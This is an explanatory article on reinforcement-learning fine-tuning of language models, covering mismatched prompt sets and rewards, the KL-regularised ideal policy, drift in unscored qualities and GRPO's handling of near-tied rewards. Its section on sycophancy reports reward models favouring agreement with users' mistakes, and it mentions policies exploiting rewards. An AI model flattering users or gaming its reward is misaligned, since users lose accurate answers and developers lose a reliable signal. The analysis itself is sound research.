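# When the Prompts and the Reward in RL Fine-Tuning Measure Different Things

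## What are the prompts and the reward each for, and when do they not match?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a large corpus and then, usually, to imitate example answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers have used this method to make chatbots follow instructions, to reduce offensive output and, more recently, to improve models' mathematics and programming.

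Besides the model, a developer has to supply a prompt set and a reward. The prompt set is the collection of questions or opening lines to which the model responds. The reward turns each response into a number, and it can be a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer, or a second trained model. The method doesn't require the prompts and the reward to match. A developer can take questions about everyday social situations, score the responses for rudeness, and the training will run without an error message. What the model learns from such a pairing depends on what happens in a single training step.

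### One training step

In RL terms, the language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this setting is much simpler than RL for games or robots. The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action with one score, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

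1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from the prompt set.
2. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt. It picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the responses to one prompt differ.
3. The reward function gives each response a number.
4. The program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward that the policy ordinarily gets on that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage.
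5. The program adjusts the model's parameters a little, so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less so. The larger the advantage, the stronger the adjustment.

RL fine-tuning does not require showing the model a correct answer. The policy learns only from the responses it generates, which depend largely on the prompts, and a response it never generates cannot be scored. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B had never produced it in 10,000 samples, and still never did after training. Partial credit can loosen this limit if the model generates near misses. With such a reward, a smaller model went from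 about 0.5% to nearly 50%.

Over many steps, the training tries to maximise this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the prompt set, $x$ a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $r$ the reward. The first term is the average reward for the policy's responses to prompts from $D$. The second is the KL penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL, and the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given increase in the divergence.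 Without the penalty, the policy can lose its fluency or find odd texts that score well for bad reasons. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch the penalty off.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form, but computing it would mean adding up over every possible response, so developers approach it in small steps. Two algorithms for doing so come up constantly. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), caps each update: once the probability of a sampled word has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, moving it further brings no gain. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the cap but drops the extra network that PPO normally uses to estimate the baseline, and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

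$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

as the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$. The division by the standard deviation is called group normalisation. In the original run the groups had 64 responses and $\beta$ was 0.04.

### Social questions with a toxicity score

*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of 37,588 multiple-choice questions about everyday social life, each with three answers. In one of them, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the model has to choose what she will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Other questions are about why somebody did something, how the people around them will feel, or what must have happened beforehand. Sap and colleagues built the set to measure social and emotional intelligence in computer models, meaning the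 ability to infer what people want, feel and are likely to do.

The set measures that ability imperfectly. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), people rated the plausibility of every answer to 125 of the questions. The official answers averaged 3.86 and the highest-rated answers 3.98, so the official answer is not always the one rated most plausible. But the gap is small, and there is little doubt about what the questions are for.

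The reward in the running example comes from a different line of work. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, wanted a model that writes less offensive text. One of their rewards was 1 minus the toxicity score of the response, computed without the prompt. The score came from Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). Their prompts suited this reward because they came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a collection assembled for studying toxic output. It contains the opening halves of 100,000 sentences from the web, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Toxic text is rare online, so an ordinary sample would have contained little of it.

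Suppose a developer keeps this reward but takes the prompts from Social IQa, giving the policy the situation and the question and letting it answer in its own words. Reusing questions this way is common. The training in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used only the text of about 13,000 prompts, 10,000 of them from two existing datasets, and left out any reference answers. The researchers built new rewards for those prompts, but the developer in this example does not. A group of four responses to the question about Alex might then look like this, with invented toxicity scores.

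| Response | Sensible? | Toxicity | Reward | Advantage (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will mop it up. | yes | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.6 |
| She will taste the food. | no | 0.03 | 0.97 | +0.5 |
| She will run around in the mess. | no | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.6 |
| She will mop up the damn mess. | yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | −1.7 |

The training step makes both foolish answers more likely and one of the two sensible answers much less likely. This is the correct update for teaching the model not to swear.

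The construction is the same whichever classifier supplies the score. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service, so a developer who starts now will need a different classifier.

### What it means for prompts and reward not to match

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. They call these things constructs, and they ask whether each test reflects the construct it is meant to reflect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this approach to language models, whose "mathematical reasoning" is no more directly visible than a person's extraversion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, describe the steps for measuring a concept. Researchers start with a broad and contested concept,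 narrow it to an explicitly defined construct, and then build an instrument to measure it. For Perspective, the concept was roughly online abuse. The construct was toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. The instrument was the classifier.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. In Social IQa, the task is to choose among three answers, and the metric is the share of correct choices. A developer who uses a benchmark's questions as prompts but scores the responses with a different reward keeps the task without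 the metric. The questions still reflect the benchmark's original purpose. For Social IQa, Sap and colleagues chose situations in which good and bad social reasoning lead to different answers. The responses still contain that difference, but the new reward may not reflect it.

Construct mismatch means that the prompt set was built for one construct and the reward measures another. Hartmann and colleagues describe a different problem, construct-measure mismatch, in which researchers use an instrument to support claims about something it was not designed to measure, such as using a toxicity score to study hate speech or political incivility. In the running example, the construct mismatch would remain even if the toxicity score measured toxicity perfectly.

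When people say a prompt set does not suit a reward, they may mean any of four problems, and a run can have one without the others.

The reward may hardly vary on these prompts. A question about spilled food rarely provokes an insult, so a well-behaved model will usually give four polite answers. If all four score 0.98, each reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. The rewards in the table above differ appreciably only because of a swear word. Reward variance, the spread of rewards among the policy's responses to one prompt, can be too low even when the classifier is flawless. Prompts designed to test for toxicity are more likely to produce varied responses. Gehman and colleagues tested five models on such prompts and found that, for roughly half of even the non-toxic ones, each model wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.

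The reward can also be wrong even when it varies. Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, which are a different kind of text from short answers to questions about Alex and her kitchen floor. The prompts given to a reward model can differ from those in its training data (prompt shift), and so can the responses (response shift). Strictly speaking, a classifier that reads only the response is exposed only to response shift, but it misses whatever depends on the question. It gives "She had it coming" the same score whether the comment is about an injury, where it is cruel, or a well-earned prize, where it is harmless.

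Even a reward that varies and is accurate can fail to score the task that the prompts set. The two foolish answers in the table scored well because they were polite, and a better toxicity classifier would rank them just as high. This mismatch is especially likely with Social IQa. Sap and colleagues collected many of the wrong answers by asking people for right answers to a different question about the same situation, so that tone would not give the solution away. They found very small differences in emotional tone between these wrong answers and the correct ones. The wording still gives some clue, since BERT-large, a language model of the time, picked the right answer 45.5% of the time from the answers alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But that clue is unlikely to be offensiveness, which is mostly what a toxicity score measures.

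The same parameters produce answers about Alex and replies to legal questions, requests for code and angry customers, so a habit that the policy picks up on social questions may turn up on other prompts where nobody wanted it. A habit that the developer did want everywhere may also stay confined to social questions. Both problems can arise in well-matched runs too, but a mismatch makes them more pressing because the developer may not know which habit the policy has picked up. Clay and colleagues found that even when the reward is a random number, the effect on a model's abilities depends on which prompts it trains on.

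The four do not always occur together. For example, a random reward varies a great deal but has nothing to do with the task, and an accurate toxicity classifier has almost no variance on polite prompts. A reward that measures what the prompts call for does not guarantee a good model either. The reward in *Sotopia-RL* (2025) scores how well a model achieves its goals in social tasks, which is what the tasks call for. The researchers worried that a model focused on its goals might become less safe, so they tested its toxicity separately. In the work on *DR Tulu* (2025), a model for research tasks, the highest training reward did not always coincide with the best evaluation results.

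A mismatch can also be deliberate and harmless. A developer who wants a model to be polite on any subject may reasonably train with a toxicity reward on social riddles, tax questions and programming tasks alike. The prompts then serve as a sample of the situations where the model should be polite, and it does not matter that they were written for another purpose. Evaluators do the same. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), researchers applied one toxicity measure to the outputs of many unrelated tasks, and accepted a less precise definition of toxicity in order to do so. A developer who also cares about the answers themselves can score both with a weighted sum of several rewards, a method Wu and colleagues used for long answers to factual questions.

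Whether a mismatch is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the run and what they say about it afterwards. The running example could support the claim that the model is now less likely to swear when people ask it about social situations, provided that the reward varied enough for the model to learn from it. But it wouldn't support the claim that the model is now better at social reasoning, however many Social IQa questions were used in training, because a better inference about Alex never earned a higher score.

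## Does the choice of prompts change what the reward asks for?

A model trained on social questions does not necessarily get practice at social reasoning, because that depends on the reward. The training objective's best policy has an exact formula, in which the mix of prompts has no effect on which responses gain probability. A quality that the reward does not score can change only if it correlates with something the reward does score.

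### The best policy for a single prompt

Take one prompt $x$, and suppose that training can give each possible response any probability at all. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

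The bottom of the fraction is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. These products do not add up to 1 over all responses, but dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

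*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used this formula to train models on human comparisons without an RL loop, and Lambert goes through the algebra line by line. The formula is much older. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists were using it by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

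It is easiest to read as a statement about two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

In the question about Alex and the spilled food, "She will mop it up" had a reward of 0.98 and the version with a swear word 0.55. With $\beta=0.25$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the polite answer over the rude one by about 5.6. With the much weaker penalty of 0.04 from the DeepSeekMath run, the factor would be about 47,000. But the foolish answer that Alex will run around in the mess also scored 0.98, so its odds against the sensible answer are the same in the ideal policy as in the reference model. If the reference model gave mopping ten times the probability of running around, the ideal policy does too, regardless of how long training lasts.

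### Why the mix of prompts drops out

The full objective is an average over the prompt set. Written as a sum, with $D(x)$ for the share of training that prompt $x$ gets, it is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each bracket contains only the policy's probabilities for its own prompt. If the policy can set these separately for every prompt, the ideal policy maximises each bracket separately. Multiplying a bracket by a positive number does not move its maximum, so a prompt set that is 90% social questions and 10% tax questions has the same ideal policy as one with the proportions reversed. All that matters is whether a prompt is in the set, because the objective does not constrain the policy's responses to prompts outside it.

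Suppose a developer adds the same amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt, such as a bonus for prompts about social life. Every product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for that prompt grows by the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Their sum $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor, so the factor cancels when each product is divided by $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards have the same ideal policy. GRPO also removes $f(x)$ at every training step, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward.

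This affects how to interpret the results of a mismatched run. If answers about spilled food average 0.98 on a politeness reward and answers about a quarrel average 0.80, the policy learns nothing from the difference, which may only mean that quarrels are a less pleasant subject. A developer who replaces the quarrels with spilled food will see the average reward rise without any learning. With reward models trained on human comparisons, scores may not be comparable across prompts. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so, as Rafailov and colleagues also show, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, and the data can't determine that amount.

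Only a difference in reward between responses to the same prompt can make a better inference worth more than a worse one, so the choice of prompts cannot do this.

### What happens to a quality that the reward leaves out

Let $c$ be a quality that the reward does not score. Here $c$ is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so its average is the model's accuracy. Write $w=e^{r/\beta}$ for the weight that the formula gives to a response. The ideal policy's accuracy on a prompt is the weighted average $\mathbb{E}[cw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the reference model's responses. Subtracting the original accuracy $\mathbb{E}[c]$ leaves

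$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(c,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance, $\mathbb{E}[cw]-\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$, is positive if correct answers tend to have larger weights than wrong ones, negative if they tend to have smaller ones, and zero if correctness and weight are unrelated. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this rule for any bounded quality of a response in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

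Suppose a model answers a social question, and a reward for gentle language gives 1.0 to gentle answers and 0.5 to blunt ones. Suppose also that correct answers are blunt more often than wrong ones, as could happen when the true explanation of somebody's behaviour is unflattering. With $\beta=0.25$, gentle answers get a weight of $e^4\approx54.6$ and blunt ones get $e^2\approx7.4$.

| Answer | Reward | Weight | Share in reference model | Share in ideal policy |
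|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and gentle | 1.0 | 54.6 | 40% | 57.4% |
| Correct and blunt | 0.5 | 7.4 | 30% | 5.8% |
| Wrong and gentle | 1.0 | 54.6 | 25% | 35.8% |
| Wrong and blunt | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5% | 1.0% |

Gentle answers rise from 65% to about 93%, as the developer wanted, but accuracy falls from 70% to about 63%. The change in accuracy, −6.8 percentage points, is the covariance (about −2.6) divided by the average weight (about 38.1).

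The reward does not penalize correct answers. Training leaves accuracy unchanged within each group, at 62% for gentle answers and 86% for blunt ones. But the policy has moved most of its probability from blunt answers to gentle ones, which are less often correct.

If tone is instead independent of correctness, with 65% of answers still gentle and 70% still correct, the reference model's answers are 45.5% gentle and correct, 24.5% blunt and correct, 19.5% gentle and wrong, and 10.5% blunt and wrong. Training again raises the share of gentle answers to about 93%, but accuracy stays at 70% because gentle answers are now correct as often as blunt ones. If correct answers had tended to be gentler, accuracy would have risen, and the developer might have credited the social prompts.

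The covariance has to be measured among responses to the same prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the prompts are easy, with 90% of answers correct and 80% gentle, and half are hard, with 50% correct and 50% gentle. Within each kind of prompt, tone and correctness are unrelated. A developer who pools all the answers and applies the formula will find that gentle answers are more often correct and predict a rise in accuracy from 70% to about 74%. The true change is zero, because the pooled correlation comes entirely from differences between prompts, which cancel. Measuring the right covariance requires several responses per prompt, which GRPO generates anyway, and a way to tell which are correct.

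### How far the drift goes

For a quality that is either present or absent, Shapira and colleagues write the same change as

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

where $p$ is the share of the reference model's responses that have the quality, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of responses with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and close to zero when the model almost always, or almost never, gets the answer right. A mismatched reward is therefore more likely to disturb a skill that the model has only half learned.

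When the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(c,r)/\beta$. This approximation needs only the raw reward. In the example with the blunt correct answers and $\beta=5$, it gives a loss of 0.55 percentage points, and the exact loss is 0.54. At $\beta=0.25$ it gives the right direction but overestimates the loss, at 11 points when the exact figure is 6.8.

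Stronger optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues point out that exponential weights make a few very high rewards count for more and more as the penalty weakens. Suppose that 70% of answers are correct and all score 0.8, while 90% of wrong answers score 0.6 and the other 10% score 1.0. At $\beta=0.25$, accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. At $\beta=0.05$, it falls to 30%, because the wrong answers that score 1.0, originally rare, now make up most of the answers. A developer who compared only average scores, which are higher for correct answers, would not predict this fall.

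Without a KL penalty, the objective no longer determines accuracy. In the gentleness example, accuracy approaches 62% as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, but at exactly zero, any policy that is always gentle earns the maximum reward, however accurate its answers are. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that selects the reward-maximising policy closest to the original model. If developers switch it off, what happens to an unscored quality depends on the details of the training run.

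Some evidence suggests that real reward models push in the direction the rule predicts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This is an indirect test, because picking the best of several responses is not RL training. However, a version of the model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version from before RL.

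The rule also covers rewards that don't judge quality at all. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study a reward equal to the log of the probability that the original model gives to its own response. At $\beta=1$, the ideal policy squares the original model's probability for each response and rescales the results, which makes likely responses likelier. Whether this improves the answers depends on the covariance between the model's confidence and the true reward, so a model that is confident when it is right gets better without anyone checking its answers. Their experiments on reasoning tasks are consistent with this.

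Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest correction that prevents an unwanted drift. In the gentleness example, their formula gives a penalty of about 0.077 for wrong answers, which would keep accuracy at 70%. This penalty is small compared with the 0.5 difference between gentle and blunt. But applying it requires a program that can recognise wrong answers, and a developer who had one could have included correctness in the reward from the start.

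### Where real training departs from the formula

A real run stops long before it reaches the ideal policy, so the mix of prompts affects how far the policy gets on each of them. A prompt that appears ten times as often gets ten times as many updates. The algorithms also weight prompts. *CPGD* (2025) points out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each prompt a different weight. That weight multiplies the reward but not the KL penalty, so the penalty's relative strength also varies between prompts. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), changing such weights improved learning in models that started RL from scratch. Where the reward hardly varies between responses, learning can be so slow that the ideal policy is a poor guide to the trained one.

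Random rewards show how far practice can depart from the formula. If every response gets a random number between 0 and 1, every response has the same expected reward, 0.5. A reward that doesn't depend on the response cancels out of the formula, so the ideal policy under any KL penalty is the unchanged reference model. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model, on such rewards. After 400 steps on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on the GSM8K word problems had fallen from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following had fallen by only two or three points. On 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. With a finite number of samples, some responses always get high scores by chance, and training moves the policy towards them on the prompts it uses. According to the formula, neither the number of prompts nor their breadth should matter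 here, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the two prompt sets differed in both.

A small change in the prompt set may change which behavior the reward favors. Xu trained a large model on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each, and then trained another after removing about 200 prompts that people had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. The two models performed very differently on several safety and values benchmarks. Xu trained only one model on each prompt set, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

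The formula also treats each prompt as if it had its own policy, but the prompts all share one set of parameters. The proportion of each kind of prompt therefore affects which habits prevail in the trained model.

The $r$ in the formula is the classifier's actual score, including any error. If the classifier scores a response 0.2 too high, then at $\beta=0.25$ the ideal policy makes the odds of that response about 2.2 times what they should be. This distortion will be common on any kind of prompt where the classifier often makes that mistake.

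## What is learned when almost every response gets the same score?

A toxicity classifier returns a continuous score, so four polite answers to the question about Alex and the spilled food rarely get exactly equal rewards, but they might get 0.996, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.996. On a prompt that provokes some rude answers, the rewards might be 0.90, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.30. An algorithm that uses the raw differences between rewards learns almost nothing from the near-tied group. GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, so the near-tied group changes the policy about as much as the spread-out one.

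### Why a small spread means a small gradient

Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The length of the gradient measures how fast it rises. For rewards between −1 and 1, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

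Here $V(x)$ is the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, $\theta$ is the parameters, and $L$ is the response length in tokens. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. STD is the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of its variance.

The reason is easiest to see when the gradient is written as an average over the policy's responses:

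$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-V(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is the response's advantage, and the second is the change in parameters that would make the response more probable. If every likely response scores close to the average, the first factor is close to zero for each. An unusual response might have a very different reward, but the policy rarely produces it, so it adds little to the average. The second factor can't grow large enough to offset this, because it is bounded by the softmax function, which turns the policy's raw outputs into probabilities.

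*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) derives a tighter bound from the same average, proportional to the standard deviation itself. The two example groups have standard deviations of 0.0007 and 0.34, a difference of a factor of about 480. The largest possible gradient is therefore about 60 times smaller for the near-tied prompt than for the other prompt under the 2023 bound, and about 480 times smaller under the tighter one.

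Wang and colleagues also measured gradients in models trained for multi-step tasks. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew with a prompt's reward variance. The combined contribution of the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was about the same for every prompt, so it made up most of the update on low-variance prompts. When the reward contributes little, a KL penalty mainly pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

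The policy learns little when all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, whether that reward is high or low. This is a problem if the answers are equally bad, because the policy still has plenty of room to improve, but there is little left to gain if they are equally good. Four answers that score about 0.996 for politeness are already good, so a developer who cares only about toxicity loses nothing when the policy fails to learn from them.

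### The benchmark test of 2023

Razin and colleagues looked for stuck prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from 2019 and 2020. They generated ten responses per prompt. Many prompts in NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage of text, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, had a low average reward with almost no spread. The same was true of CommonGen to a lesser degree. Instead of doing the task, the models often continued the input text, and these continuations all scored about equally badly.

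PPO training changed rewards less on prompts where almost every response initially got the same score than on other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48. Training the model to imitate example answers instead gave a correlation of only 0.05.

Slow learning could also have come from sampling too few responses to find the good ones. To rule this out, the researchers trained classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. RL still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs whose rewards initially varied little, even when the average reward started fairly high. Imitation reached a high reward quickly on those inputs.

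On NarrativeQA, RL alone ended with an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for varied output did not improve this, but a phase of imitation before RL raised it to 0.54. A shorter imitation phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, still led to 96% of the final reward that the full phase gave.

These models could not yet follow instructions, and a current chat model will seldom produce ties for that reason. Its responses tie on a toxicity reward because they are already non-toxic, so training it to imitate more polite answers would not make the scores vary.

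### Accurate reward models can lead to slow training

A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it soon grew. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that it cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the reward variance is low. The time that the expected reward needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

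$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

which is the average reward variance of the initial policy over the prompt set, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The same limit applies to the quality that the developer really wants, even when training uses only an approximation of it. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

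Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it orders correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores. A classifier could rank the four near-tied answers perfectly and still give them scores only a thousandth apart. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy that sets each response's probability separately, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, so the policy soon favours that response.

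The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. Suppose it gives one response a high reward and all others the same low reward. A policy that sometimes writes the high-reward response learns quickly, but if a policy almost never writes it, nearly all its responses get the same reward. Similarly, a toxicity classifier may give clearly different scores to a raw pretrained model's outputs but nearly identical scores to a polite chat model's. Changing the prompts can have the same effect, since they also determine which responses are likely.

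For their main experiment, the researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models to approximate it, using different mixtures of responses from the policy and from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that ranked responses the same way but with smaller gaps between their scores. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with each one.

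| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, even training with the uncompressed true reward did worse than training with one of its approximations. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards. The approximations lost some of their advantage with longer training, because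 the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could even fall.

A further experiment used four public reward models to train several language models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. High variance makes training fast but doesn't ensure that the true reward improves. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained.

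Razin and colleagues considered multiplying every reward by a constant, which would raise the variance. They warn that this also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary runs it did not change the pattern of results.

### What GRPO does with a near-tie

GRPO similarly multiplies the reward differences, but by a different factor in each group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies them by about 1,400 in the near-tied group and about 3 in the spread-out one.

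| | Near-tied group | Spread-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.996, 0.995, 0.997, 0.996 | 0.90, 0.20, 0.95, 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0007 | 0.34 |
| Reward minus group average | 0, −0.001, +0.001, 0 | +0.31, −0.39, +0.36, −0.29 |
| GRPO advantage | 0, −1.4, +1.4, 0 | +0.9, −1.1, +1.1, −0.8 |
| GRPO advantage, with 0.01 added to the standard deviation | 0, −0.09, +0.09, 0 | +0.9, −1.1, +1.0, −0.8 |

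A difference of two thousandths in the classifier's output produces a larger gap in advantage than the difference between a polite answer and a rude one. The gap is 2.8 between the two extremes of the near-tied group and at most 2.2 in the spread-out group. The formula removes the overall scale of the rewards, so a group in which every gap was a thousand times smaller would have the same advantages. The only exception is an exact tie, where the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero.

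The distortion is much milder with right-or-wrong rewards. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives 0.331 as the smallest non-zero standard deviation for a group of eight such rewards, so the multiplier never exceeds about 3. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that GRPO's update for such a group equals the standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the right and wrong responses. The update is largest when the answers split evenly and smaller when they nearly agree. Continuous scores lack this protection because the gap between two scores can be arbitrarily small.

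The small differences that GRPO amplifies are also the most likely to be errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the observed reward gap into a true gap and the judge's random error. Suppose a classifier's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each group has four responses. A response that is truly 0.3 better than its group's average gets a positive advantage almost every time, while one that is truly 0.001 better gets a positive advantage only about 55% of the time. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but if the classifier consistently scores, say, shorter answers 0.001 higher, GRPO pushes the policy towards short answers as strongly as if the gap were large.

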